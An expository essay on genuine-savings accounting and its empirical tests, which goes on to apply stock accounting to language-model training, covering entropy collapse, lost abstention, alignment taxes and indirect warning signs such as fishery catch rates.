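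Dietz and Neumayer discuss a proposal to let the shadow price rise towards infinity as a stock approaches its critical level. The sum would then fall steeply before the fishery collapsed. But economists usually estimate these prices by asking how much people would pay to avoid a small loss, and they have no reliable way to extend the answers to the loss of something essential.

The alternative is to give each irreplaceable stock its own floor. The country then has to keep genuine savings from going negative and keep every irreplaceable stock at or above its floor. A surplus elsewhere can't make up for breaching a floor. Each floor is in physical units, so an observer can check it without knowing any prices.

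Floors should apply only where there is no substitute. A rule against any reduction in the ore would have stopped the frugal mining country from producing anything, even though it could use its ore indefinitely without harming later generations. Floors also need a safety margin. If the fishery's managers set the limit at exactly 10,000 tonnes, a single year's catch could take the stock from safely above it to below the point of no return. With a floor of 13,000 tonnes, at the current rate of fishing, they would have had a warning while there was still time to stop.

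## How well genuine savings has predicted later welfare

If a country's accounts were complete and its prices correct, its genuine savings would equal the discounted total of all its later changes in consumption. Real accounts meet neither condition, so the published figures may not equal that total. Economists can test the figures by comparing countries' genuine savings in the 1970s with how their consumption changed afterward.

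### The test

For each country and starting year, researchers calculate savings per person and the discounted total of the changes in consumption per person that followed. They then fit a line through all the points:

later changes in consumption = β₀ + β₁ × savings + error.

In theory, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1, so each extra dollar of savings is matched by an extra dollar of later gains. If β₁ is positive but well below 1, countries that save more still do better later, but by less than the accounts imply. Researchers also expect β₁ to move towards 1 as the accounts include more stocks. That prediction matters most for detecting drawdown, because testing it shows whether counting an extra stock makes the accounts a better guide to later welfare.

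A short test can make a sound indicator look useless, because the theory covers the whole future and most tests stop after 10 or 20 years. A five-year test of the country that lived off a fund and kept its consumption at 100 for ten years would show savings followed by no gain.

### Does subtracting depletion improve the forecast?

Three early tests used the World Bank's figures, which begin in 1970. *Genuine savings* (Ferreira and Vincent, 2005) covered 93 countries and compared each country's current consumption with its average consumption over the next ten years. *Testing genuine saving* (Hamilton, 2005) tested whether savings in years such as 1976 predicted consumption over the following decades. *Comprehensive Wealth and Future Consumption* (Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent, 2008) studied 64 developing countries, using savings from 1970 to 1982 and a 20-year horizon.

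*Genuine Savings and Sustainability* collects the values of β₁. For Hamilton's test it gives those that the World Bank published in 2006, one for each starting year from 1976 to 1980:

| Savings measure | Ferreira and Vincent | Hamilton | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving | −0.02 | 0.76 to 1.23 | −0.64 |
| Net saving (minus wear on capital) | 0.13 | 0.21 to 0.98 | −0.64 |
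| Green saving (also minus resource depletion) | 0.13 | 0.78 to 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Green saving plus education | 0.04 | – | – |
| Green saving adjusted for population growth | – | 0.36 to 0.78 | 0.56 |

The 2008 test gives the best evidence for subtracting depletion. Countries that saved more did worse later if depletion was left in their savings, but better once it was subtracted, although β₁ stayed significantly below 1. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the World Bank's savings rates indicate future consumption only if they subtract depletion, but wanted better estimates of capital before saying so with confidence.

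The other two tests offer less support. In Ferreira and Vincent's test, subtracting depletion left β₁ almost unchanged. In Hamilton's test, the five values average 0.98 for gross saving and 1.03 for green saving, so gross saving came just as close to 1 even though it ignores both worn-out machines and lost oil. Green saving explained somewhat more of the variation between countries. The World Bank's report also found that savings were falsely reassuring for some countries and falsely alarming for others.

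Of the three tests, only Ferreira and Vincent's added education spending. This made the forecast worse, perhaps because spending is a poor measure of skills.

Their results also differed sharply between OECD members, which are mostly rich, and other countries. For the full genuine savings measure, β₁ was −0.27 in the OECD and 0.32 elsewhere. They suggested that technological progress, which the accounts omit, drives much of the growth in rich countries.

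Better data have not changed the findings much. The World Bank made four major revisions to its estimates between 2006 and 2021, and *Resource Rents, Genuine Savings and Sustainable Development* (2024) repeated the 2005 and 2008 tests with the revised estimates. The original papers hadn't listed their countries, so the researchers reconstructed the samples from the countries with complete data. The results of the 2005 test hardly changed. In the 2008 test, the measures that include depletion mostly fitted the theory even less well.

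The link was stronger in poorer countries. With data up to 2021 and more countries, the researchers could no longer reject a β₁ of 1 for genuine savings outside the OECD. The same was true of sub-Saharan Africa over 20 years. But a failure to reject 1 could also result from an imprecise estimate, and the researchers warn that economic statistics in sub-Saharan Africa are often poor.

The paper considers several reasons for the weak link elsewhere. People in rich countries may consume little more as their economies grow. Some recorded investment may also have created nothing of lasting value, because officials chose bad projects or owners moved the money abroad. In that case, the accounts would show a forest exchanged for a factory when the country had lost the forest and gained very little.

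All these tests are weak on unmeasured value because they judge savings by later consumption as national accounts record it, which leaves out clean air and most other things that nobody buys. If a country polluted its rivers while its recorded consumption rose, the tests would count it as a success and treat an earlier warning about the rivers as an error.

A 2009 study by Gnègnè used other outcomes, including infant mortality, in 36 developing countries. *Genuine Savings and Sustainability* reports that higher savings went with improvements in infant mortality and the Human Development Index, a score that combines income, health and education. Of the measures tested, conventional net saving had the weakest link with infant mortality but the strongest with the index, so the ranking of savings measures depends on the outcome used.

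### Britain since 1765

Greasley, Hanley and colleagues (2014) reconstructed British savings from 1765 to 2000 in *Testing Genuine Savings as a forward-looking indicator of future well-being*, which allowed them to test predictions over longer horizons. They pieced together some of the early figures, such as investment, from averages for whole decades.

On their figures, genuine savings rose from less than 2% of GDP in the 1760s to about 9% by 1910, turned negative during the world wars, and reached about 14% in the 1960s. Genuine savings then halved, partly because of North Sea oil. Mineral depletion, mostly coal, averaged around 2% of GDP in the two centuries before 1960 but peaked at about 7% in the 1980s.

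Consumption data start in 1870. With a discount rate of 2.5%, the values of β₁ were:

| Horizon | Net saving | Green saving | Genuine savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.46 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| 50 years | −0.22 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 100 years | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

In the bottom row, β₁ approaches 1 as the accounts include more stocks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 100-year periods overlap heavily. The outcome data end in 2009, so the periods can start no later than 1909, which leaves about 40 starting years. Periods that start one year apart share 99 of their 100 years, so the result is closer to one independent observation than to 40.

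Two series that both trend upwards can also look related when they aren't. Economists guard against this by testing for cointegration, which means checking that the gap between the series doesn't drift over time. Genuine savings and later consumption passed this test only at the 20-year horizon. At 50 years, genuine savings was almost useless as a predictor.

When Greasley and colleagues adjusted British genuine savings for population growth, which spreads the country's wealth among more people, the measure was negative for the whole of the nineteenth century. This was a false alarm, since real wages rose over every hundred-year span in their data. They suspect that their estimate of total wealth, which they had to infer from consumption, exaggerated the effect of population growth.

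### The effect of adding technology

Data on real wages go back to 1765, and wages rose more than the accounts predicted. Over 100 years, each extra pound of genuine savings was associated with £2.71 of later wage gains. Wage earners' share of income may have risen, which would explain part of the excess. Something the accounts left out was probably also growing.

Greasley and colleagues tried to include technological progress in the measure. They used *total factor productivity*, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour and capital. If output grows by 3% and the combined inputs by 2%, productivity grows by about 1%. They added the present value of the next 20 or 30 years of productivity growth to savings. The wage coefficient fell to between 1.16 and 1.37. For consumption over 100 years, one version of the measure passed the strict test that β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1 jointly.

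Hanley, Oxley and colleagues extended the test to the United States and Germany in *Empirical Testing of Genuine Savings as an Indicator of Weak Sustainability*. Qasim, Oxley and McLaughlin report in *Genuine Savings as a Test of New Zealand Weak Sustainability* that, with technology included, β₁ for the three countries together was 1.12 or 1.16 over 50 years, depending on the method. Results from later work on Australia and Ireland were broadly consistent with the British result.

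Sweden is the exception. Qasim and colleagues report that Lindmark, Nguyen Thu and Stage rejected the hypothesis using Swedish data from 1850 to 2000. An earlier reconstruction estimated that Swedish genuine savings were negative in the nineteenth century and positive from around 1910. *Genuine Savings and Sustainability* suggests that this pattern may reflect how the researchers priced pollution.

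Including technology improves the predictions partly because of how the technology entry is calculated. The entry for 1900 uses productivity growth up to 1920 or 1930, which nobody in 1900 could have known. In a 20-year test, the same years of growth therefore contribute to both the forecast and the outcome. This overlap matters less over 100 years, but anyone looking for a warning at the time would still have had to guess future productivity.

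The productivity entry is also very large. In Britain it averaged 21% of GDP from 1950 to 1999, about three times mineral depletion at its peak. Because productivity is a residual, made up of whatever the measured inputs don't explain, it may count the benefits of education twice. Still, these tests show that an omitted stock can matter more than all the entries economists have refined. In Britain, the main omitted stock seems to have been growing, so the reported total was too low.

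### Twenty-five countries since 1850

In *Tracing sustainability in the long run*, McLaughlin, Ducoing and Oxley (2024) assembled a database of genuine savings for 25 countries. It begins in 1850, but only a few series go back that far. Those for Spain and New Zealand, for example, start in 1950, and Cambodia's starts in 1970. Unlike Hamilton and Clemens's formula, the basic measure adds forest growth and doesn't subtract carbon emissions. It also leaves out fisheries, biodiversity and some major air pollutants.

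Genuine savings averaged 7.8% of GDP, and in most countries they were negative only for short periods, often during wars or the Great Depression. In Chile and Venezuela they were negative for much longer. Chile's genuine savings per head averaged below zero between 1950 and 1990 because the country didn't reinvest enough of what it earned from copper. Australia also had a large mining industry, but it reinvested the proceeds and its genuine savings stayed positive.

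A drawdown indicator should pick out these contrasts, but genuine savings is a poor guide to when consumption will fall. *Genuine Savings and Sustainability* describes earlier work by Rubio, who found negative genuine savings in Venezuela for almost the whole period from the 1930s to the 1980s, even though the country's economic record over those years didn't look unsustainable. This doesn't refute the warning, since the theory says only that consumption must fall at some point.

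Adding technology turned most of the negative readings in the database positive. If productivity made up for the lost resources, the new total is right. But anyone who looked only at that total would no longer see that countries such as Chile had failed to replace what they extracted.

The price assigned to carbon emissions can also determine whether global genuine savings are positive or negative. At $51 or $131 per tonne, McLaughlin and colleagues find that global savings stayed positive outside the Depression and the Second World War. The higher price assumes that governments will control emissions. If they never do, the estimated price is $1,455 per tonne, and the past century and a half of growth appears unsustainable. Past emissions are the same in each case, so whether past growth counts as sustainable depends on a forecast of future policy.

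### One country, two sets of accounts

All these studies start from the conventional savings figure, largely without checking it. McGrath, McLaughlin and Hanley (2025), in *Saving or Investing for the Future*, checked it for 33 countries by comparing the World Bank's data with AMECO, the European Commission's economic database.

Statisticians can calculate a country's gross saving in two ways that should give the same answer:

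national income − consumption = domestic investment + current account balance.

The current account balance is roughly what the country earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays out. Net saving is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can change it a lot. If income is 100, consumption is 80 and wear on capital is 16, net saving is 4. Overestimating consumption by just 1% would reduce measured net saving to 3.2, a fall of a fifth.

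Switching the savings data from one source to the other changed genuine savings by an average of 0.92% of national income a year, while the charge for resource depletion averaged only 0.4%. In seven countries, the switch reversed the sign of genuine savings in at least one year, and in Cyprus the two figures once differed by more than 20% of national income.

The two methods could also disagree within a single database. In the World Bank's data for Iceland in 2012, genuine savings were −1.7% of national income by the first method and +2.3% by the second. The World Bank's two figures had opposite signs in at least one year after 2000 for six of the 33 countries. The average gap between the methods was 0.1% of national income in AMECO and 0.8% in the World Bank's data.

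Depletion was bound to be small in this comparison because most of the 33 countries are rich and extract few resources. In a country like Chile or Venezuela, depletion would be far larger than an error of 0.9%. But McGrath and colleagues expect larger errors in poorer countries too, and genuine savings there are more often close to zero, where a modest error can change the sign.

They advise policymakers to look for persistently low savings instead of drawing conclusions from whether savings are positive or negative in a single year. Their data mostly support this. In Malta, the two sources differed by 3.4% of national income in a typical year, but their long-run averages were almost identical, at 12.6% and 12.4%. Greece averaged −3.4% in one source and −3.8% in the other, so its record is poor in both.

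Averaging removes only errors that vary from year to year. Before 1995, Italy's savings averaged 13.2% in the World Bank's data and 10.1% in AMECO's, because the two sources differed in the same direction for decades. Omitting a stock from the accounts every year causes the same kind of lasting error. Waiting for a persistent pattern also delays any warning, and McGrath and colleagues don't say how low savings must be, or for how long, before a government should worry.

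### Measuring the change or measuring the wealth

Genuine savings adds up a year's gains and losses in a country's wealth. The alternative is to estimate the country's total wealth at two dates and subtract the earlier figure from the later one. The World Bank has moved towards this approach. In 2021 it named the change in total wealth per person as its preferred measure of sustainability, and its 2024 wealth report was the first without a section on genuine savings.

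One of the World Bank's reasons is that its savings figures omit population growth, new technology and resource discoveries. McGrath and colleagues object that researchers have already found ways to add all three, and that the Bank offered no evidence that direct estimates work better. Savings figures also need less data and can go back to the eighteenth century, whereas direct estimates start in 1990.

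The objection seems fair, particularly because direct estimates also magnify errors. Suppose a country's wealth grows from 1,000 to 1,005. If statisticians value the closing stock half a percent too low, the growth disappears. If they make the same mistake at both dates, it mostly cancels out, so direct estimates work best when nobody changes the data or the prices between the two dates.

The United Nations Environment Programme has published wealth estimates since 2012. Like the World Bank, it adds up produced, natural and human capital, but uses different data and values the stocks differently. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which some countries were unsustainable according to the UN's figures but did well according to the World Bank's. The World Bank's direct wealth estimates can also contradict its savings figures for the same country and year.

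Theory can't settle these conflicts, because both approaches would give the same answer if the data were perfect. Testing them against later consumption could help, but direct estimates are too recent for a long-term test. Qasim and colleagues point out that even for savings, the World Bank had not updated its tests since its 2006 report.

McGrath and colleagues recommend using both methods, with a full estimate of wealth every five or ten years and savings figures for the years in between. They compare this to using a census to correct the running count of births and deaths. A large gap between the two methods' results would at least show that one method was missing something.

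## Keeping stock accounts for a model in training

Keeping accounts of this kind for an AI model starts with a list of what the model has before reward training begins. A *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, already has several qualities that people may value but that a reward for correct answers doesn't count. Developers can measure each of them at every *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training:

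| Stock | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy | How spread out the model's choices of the next token are, averaged over a set of prompts |
| Diversity of outputs | How much many answers to the same prompt differ |
| Calibration | How closely the model's confidence matches its success rate |
| Abstention | The share of unanswerable questions that the model declines |
| General abilities | Scores on tests of skills that the reward doesn't cover |

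Comparing two checkpoints shows how much each stock changed. As with Indonesia's timber, someone still has to find out what caused the change and decide how much it matters.

### How entropy falls as scores rise

Entropy is the clearest case, because researchers have tracked it closely alongside test scores. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. They used automatic checkers to supply the reward and applied no KL penalty. During training, they measured entropy on batches of training prompts and accuracy on separate test problems.

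Entropy fell towards zero while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The two were related by a simple formula:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. When entropy runs out, H is 0 and exp(H) is 1, so the formula implies that accuracy can't rise above b − a.

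Suppose a is 20 and b is 60. The model scores 20 when its entropy is 0.69, 30 when it is 0.41, and 40 when it is zero. Going from 20 to 30 uses 0.29 units of entropy and going from 30 to 40 uses 0.41, so the model gains fewer points per unit as its entropy falls.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models, then used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Several training algorithms produced the same curve.

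Rewarding an answer the model already favours concentrates its choices and lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare answer spreads them out and raises it. Most rewards go to answers the model already favoured, so entropy keeps falling.

### Does lost entropy pay for the gains?

The formula alone can't show that falling entropy caused the model's accuracy to rise. Both quantities change quickly at first and then flatten, so a curve with two adjustable constants might fit them well even if neither affected the other. A better test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises.

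In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and added a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level, while accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition kept improving and ended higher than in a run without the bonus.

Later work found the same over longer training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, controlled entropy by choosing which answers the model learned from. When entropy was too low, they left out answers with above-average rewards, because learning from those usually lowers entropy further. With GRPO, a standard training algorithm, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.9% on a 2025 competition after 100,000 training samples and 9.4% after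 400,000. With entropy control, its score rose from 13.1% to 16.2%.

The ceiling of b − a applies to one way of training and isn't a limit of the model itself. Cui and colleagues say their formula describes training without entropy control and may not be universal. Their methods for preserving entropy beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 for a 32-billion-parameter one, according to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation for the training framework verl.

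Some of the lost entropy may have brought no benefit. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that common training software rounds the model's probabilities before comparing them with their earlier values. The rounding makes the algorithm restrict increases in an answer's probability too early and decreases too late, which holds back rare good answers. When the researchers removed this rounding and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose under one algorithm instead of collapsing.

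Li and colleagues got the best results by letting entropy decline slowly and steadily, from between 0.6 and 0.7 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.2 at the end, rather than preserving all of it. When they held entropy at 0.5, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. Their method needs wrong answers to raise entropy, and an improved model gives few of them.

### What is entropy worth?

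A model's entropy matters to a developer mainly because further training uses it. Users never see it, so it probably has little value in itself. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that the strength of the training signal is at most twice the entropy, under a simplified description of a language model. A model with almost no entropy can therefore learn almost nothing more from its reward, even if its answers are poor.

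Petrenko and colleagues tested how losing entropy affects later training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and then on operating apps, and also in the reverse order. GRPO removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy in the first stage, and the model then learned the second task poorly. Models trained with methods that preserve entropy did much better. A developer who plans more training should therefore give weight to preserving entropy, while one who is about to release a final version can give it almost none.

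Some of a base model's entropy is also waste. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, rewarded models for being more certain, without checking whether their answers were correct. Base models improved for about 20 steps, mostly because they got better at following instructions. For most of them, accuracy then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Models that had already learned to follow instructions, and so started with less entropy, gained little. Losing some entropy helped the base models at first, but the entropy they lost later was evidently worth keeping.

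Adding entropy can be just as useless. In a simulation by Shen with 100,000 possible actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were best, but not when fewer than five were. Most of the extra variety came from bad actions. Language models choose among a similarly large number of tokens, which may be why a plain entropy bonus often helps them little.

No single way of valuing entropy would suit every task either. Jin and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics and compared its entropy with its test scores during training. Lower entropy went with higher scores on coding (correlation −0.89) but lower scores on following instructions (+0.63).

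Entropy is also linked to two other stocks in the table, diversity and calibration. When Jin and colleagues varied the entropy bonus, runs that ended with less entropy gave less diverse answers. Their confidence also predicted accuracy less well, because the model became surer of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. An account that deducted for lost entropy and also for the resulting loss of diversity and calibration would count part of the damage twice. It makes more sense to deduct for lost diversity and calibration directly, and to value entropy separately only for its use in future training.

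### The hallucination tax

Unlike entropy, abstention directly affects users. Shi and colleagues call its loss the *hallucination tax*, because a model that stops declining unanswerable questions makes up answers instead. They tested models on 600 word problems with missing or contradictory information, 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, and 246 altered competition problems. One instruction-tuned model declined 30% of the word problems before training on mathematics and 8% afterwards, so it lost almost three quarters of an already small stock.

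The researchers counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as abstaining. If a model explained in its own words why a problem had no answer, that didn't count, so the true abstention rate may have been higher, both before and after training.

Including 10% unanswerable problems in the training data often restored abstention in the two instruction-tuned models within 50 steps. The smallest model needed a larger share. At 30%, it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions with little loss of accuracy. For one 7-billion-parameter model, raising the share from 30% to 50% did not improve abstention further, and at 50% its average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% when it was trained without unanswerable problems.

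General abilities can also be partly protected during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the *alignment tax*, which they define as a model's score on general tests before safety training (the opening balance) minus its score afterwards (the closing balance). They used small sets of general questions to find which changes to the model would damage its abilities, and removed those changes from each training step. The average gain across safety and general tests rose from 34% to 43% for one model and from 20% to 33% for another, so part of the usual loss was unnecessary. But the method protects only abilities that the general questions cover, so like the accounts, it depends on a good list of stocks.

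### The Value Alignment Tax

Training can also shift a model's moral judgements. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) changed one value and tracked what happened to others. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, security and benevolence. Models read about a social situation and an action that supported or violated a value, then gave a rating from 1 to 5. The full dataset has 29,568 cases.

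One of the paper's two measures of side effects divides the average change in another value by the change in the target. If training improves the target by 0.12 and benevolence falls by 0.06, the result is −0.5. This measure is the more useful one for an account because it shows whether the other value rose or fell, and by how much for each unit of improvement in the target.

The tax itself measures something else, namely whether values move together from case to case. Chen and Shen correlate the changes in every pair of values and combine the results:

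tax = √(sum of all squared correlations) ÷ √(number of values).

As printed, the formula includes each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, so the tax could never be less than 1. But the reported figures range from about 0.1 to 0.16, so the calculation must have left those entries out or scaled the result differently.

In one experiment, Chen and Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give less weight to power. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers:

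| Checkpoint | Gain on target, preference optimization | Tax | Gain on target, fine-tuning | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

With preference optimization, the model had made nearly all its progress by checkpoint 120. By the last checkpoint, the gain was slightly smaller and the tax had risen by a quarter, so the extra training seems to have achieved nothing. Someone tracking only the target would have seen a plateau. The evidence is thin, however. In the paper's other experiments, the tax had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02, as large as many of the differences between checkpoints. The paper's text also says fine-tuning achieved the higher gain, while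 its figures show the opposite.

The tax can be high even when nothing of value was lost. If training made a model more benevolent and more concerned with security in the same situations, the tax would rise. If training made the model less benevolent by the same amount in every situation, the tax wouldn't reflect the loss, because there would be no variation to correlate. Chen and Shen present the tax as a description of how values move together, without judging whether the changes are good or bad. Developers can use it to decide which values to examine, but it can't replace measuring each one.

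### An account for three checkpoints

Here is an invented account for a model that earns its reward on mathematics problems. All figures are changes since the start of training, in points on a 100-point scale, and a negative figure for calibration means that it got worse:

| | Weight | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 1 | +4 | +5.5 | +6 |
| Calibration | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
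| Diversity | 0.5 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **+2.75** | **+2.5** | **+0.5** |
| **Total if abstention has a weight of 1** | | **+2.5** | **+1.5** | **−1.5** |

The weights act as shadow prices. At step 600, the total is 6 − 2 − 1.5 − 2 = +0.5. If the developer decides that abstention matters as much as the task score, the last term doubles and the total becomes −1.5. The total turns negative when the abstention weight exceeds 0.625, and the measurements can't determine whether the weight should be above or below that figure.

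The change between checkpoints is more informative than the total since the start. With the original weights, the total fell by 0.25 between steps 200 and 400 and by 2 between steps 400 and 600. The checkpoint at step 200 was therefore the best of the three, even though the total was still positive at step 600. A developer who waited for the total to turn negative would have kept training for hundreds of steps after it started falling.

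Comparing checkpoints also makes some conclusions less sensitive to the weights. Between steps 400 and 600, the task score rose by only 0.5 while calibration alone fell by 1, so those steps did more harm than good even if abstention has a weight of zero. Between steps 200 and 400, however, the total fell only if abstention's weight is above a third.

Sampling error can matter as much as the weights. If a model declines about 20% of the questions on a 600-question test, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent tests is about 2.3 points, so a fall of 4 points could be partly chance. A total of +0.5 made up of several such figures is very weak evidence of a gain, because small errors can change its sign, as they can with national saving. A developer can reduce these errors by using more questions and testing each checkpoint on the same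 ones.

### What carries over from countries to models

Stock accounts are easier to keep for a model than for a country in several ways. A developer who has kept old checkpoints can run a new test on all of them, whereas statisticians can't go back and remeasure Indonesia's soil in 1970. If someone realizes after a year that the account should have included abstention, the developer can still fill in the missing figures. Measuring most of these stocks takes only a set of questions and some computing time, as long as the tests stay out of the reward.

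Developers can also find out what caused a loss by training copies of the same model in different ways, as Jin and colleagues did with entropy and Shi and colleagues did with abstention. Economists can rarely make this kind of comparison, because they can't observe, for example, what would have happened in Indonesia if nobody had cut down the forest. If a loss is serious, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but loses the progress made since then. Most losses are therefore reversible until the model is released. After that, users may already have relied on its made-up answers.

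These experiments also give a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses when abstention is restored. With 10% unanswerable problems in its training data, one of Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models declined unanswerable questions 82 percentage points more often, averaged over the three test sets. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell by an average of 2.8 points, or about 0.03 points for each point of abstention gained. If that rate also held for the invented model, restoring its four lost points of abstention would lower its task score by about 0.14 points, far less than the 2 to 4 points deducted in the account. A developer who plans to restore abstention before release should deduct only the task score lost in doing so, while one who releases the model as it is should deduct the harm to users.

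That second figure is much harder to obtain because calibration, unlike oil, has no market price to start from. The right weight also depends on the use. A novelist who wants ideas may care a lot about diversity and hardly at all about abstention, while a doctor checking a dose may have the opposite priorities, and the same model may serve both. The scale is also arbitrary, because a harder set of unanswerable questions could turn a loss of 4 points into a loss of 10. Developers can ask users what they would give up, or set a floor for a quality they don't want to trade away, but both approaches require a judgement that can't be derived from the account.

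The list of stocks is also incomplete, and nobody knows by how much. A national accountant knows that a country has forests, minerals and soil. But a base model learns from an enormous range of text, and there is no inventory of what it can do or how it tends to behave. In each experiment described here, researchers first suspected a particular loss and then built a test for it.

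## Indirect signs that an uncounted stock is running down

When a stock is missing from the accounts, economists and ecologists sometimes look at other things that should change as it shrinks: how easily people harvest it, what they pay for it, how much growth the counted inputs leave unexplained, and how quickly the system recovers from shocks.

### Catch rates

Fisheries scientists can't count the fish in the sea, so they count what boats bring back. *Catch per unit of effort* is the catch divided by the fishing effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. If boats fished at random, halving the stock would halve the catch per hour.

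But captains go where the fish are, and many species gather in dense groups. Catch rates can therefore stay high while the stock falls, a pattern called *hyperstability*. Fisheries scientists describe it with a power curve:

catch rate = constant × stock^β.

When β is 1, the catch rate is an accurate guide. When β is 0.3, it hides most of the decline:

| Fall in the stock | Fall in catch rate if β = 1 | Fall in catch rate if β = 0.3 |
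|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 80% | 38% |
| 95% | 95% | 59% |

Someone who knew β could estimate the stock from the catch rate, but the calculation would magnify any error in the catch rate. With β at 0.3, a catch rate that is 5% too high gives a stock estimate that is about 18% too high.

The best-known case is the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* (Myers and Cadigan, 1994) calls the collapse of what had been the world's largest cod fishery a social and economic disaster for the region. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of research tows that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But the share that caught more than 500 kg held steady at about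 1.5% until 1992, when it began to fall to zero.

If a typical tow caught 20 kg in the poor areas, 300 kg in the middling ones and 1,000 kg in the dense ones, the average research tow would have fallen from about 96 kg to 40 kg. A captain who could find the dense patches would have caught 1,000 kg per tow in both years. The loss of middling tows was the clearest warning, because it continued throughout the decade.

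Other fish show the same pattern as cod. In 2001, Harley, Myers and Dunn compared 297 series of catch rates with independent survey estimates and documented hyperstability in commercial fisheries. In *The illusion of plenty* (2011), Erisman, Allen and colleagues found that hyperstability had masked the collapse of two bass species in southern California, where anglers target the fish as they gather to spawn.

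Catch rates can also exaggerate a decline. Suppose a sea holds equal numbers of two species, one of which is nine times easier to catch. If the easy species falls by 90% and the other stays the same, the total number of fish falls by 45% but the combined catch rate falls by 81%. An observer who knows only that catch rates are biased therefore can't tell which way to correct them.

The closest counterpart in AI may be training a model without correct answers. The model answers each question many times and earns a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. Agreement is a proxy for correctness, much as the catch rate is for the stock. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes experiments in which this reward rose to its maximum in some runs while accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned to give the same answer to every input. For one type of network,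 this collapse became more likely as the training set grew.

*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in systems that learn in repeated rounds. Before damage becomes visible, their entropy and the diversity of their internal representations shrink while validation accuracy holds steady or improves.

These experiments support the comparison with fisheries, but they weren't designed to test it. The comparison also understates the problem for AI, because a boat's catch rate must eventually fall as the fish run out, whereas a model's reward can reach its maximum after the quality it was supposed to indicate has gone.

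### Scarcity prices

A market price might reveal a shortage earlier, because owners can profit by anticipating it. The net price method relies on Hotelling's rule, published in 1931, that rents rise at the rate of interest.

When the rule holds, today's rent depends on the rent owners expect later. If they expect a tonne of ore to earn a rent of 100 in ten years and the interest rate is 5%, the rent today should be about 61. If they learn that the ore is running out and expect 200 instead, today's rent should double to about 123. An observer who sees the jump gets ten years' warning without measuring the ore.

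If the ore is running out but the owners don't know it, the rent stays at 61. Richard Norgaard's *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* (1990) makes this a general objection to inferring scarcity from prices. If the people who control a resource know how scarce it is, we could simply ask them. If they don't, prices are as likely to reflect their ignorance as the resource's actual scarcity. We can't tell which case we are in without already knowing whether the resource is scarce.

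Norgaard's main example was Barnett and Morse's 1963 study of resource industries in the United States. They reasoned that if resources were getting scarcer, each unit would take more labour and capital to extract. From the late nineteenth century to 1957, the labour and capital needed per unit rose only in forestry. Many economists took this result as sufficient evidence that resources were not becoming scarce.

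*The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (Norgaard, 1986), an earlier version of the argument, points out that this reasoning assumes companies extract the cheapest deposits first. If they did, falling costs would mean that technology was improving faster than the deposits were getting worse. But a 1944 study of American oil and gas found that companies kept moving to new fields, where wells produced more than in the old ones. Such moves can lower costs even if technology stands still and the total amount of oil is shrinking.

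A stable copper price may show only that people have started using up something else. Responding to the usual argument that a scarce resource will have substitutes, Norgaard says that if aluminium can replace copper in electrical wiring, an analyst should ask how scarce the two metals are together.

The objection is strongest when nobody has good information. It is weaker when many traders each know a little, because a price can combine what they know and there is no single person to ask. Owners may also have reasons not to answer honestly. So a sudden price rise is some evidence of scarcity, but a low price is poor evidence of abundance. Many of the stocks that matter here also have no market. People trade landed cod, for example, but not a cod population's ability to recover.

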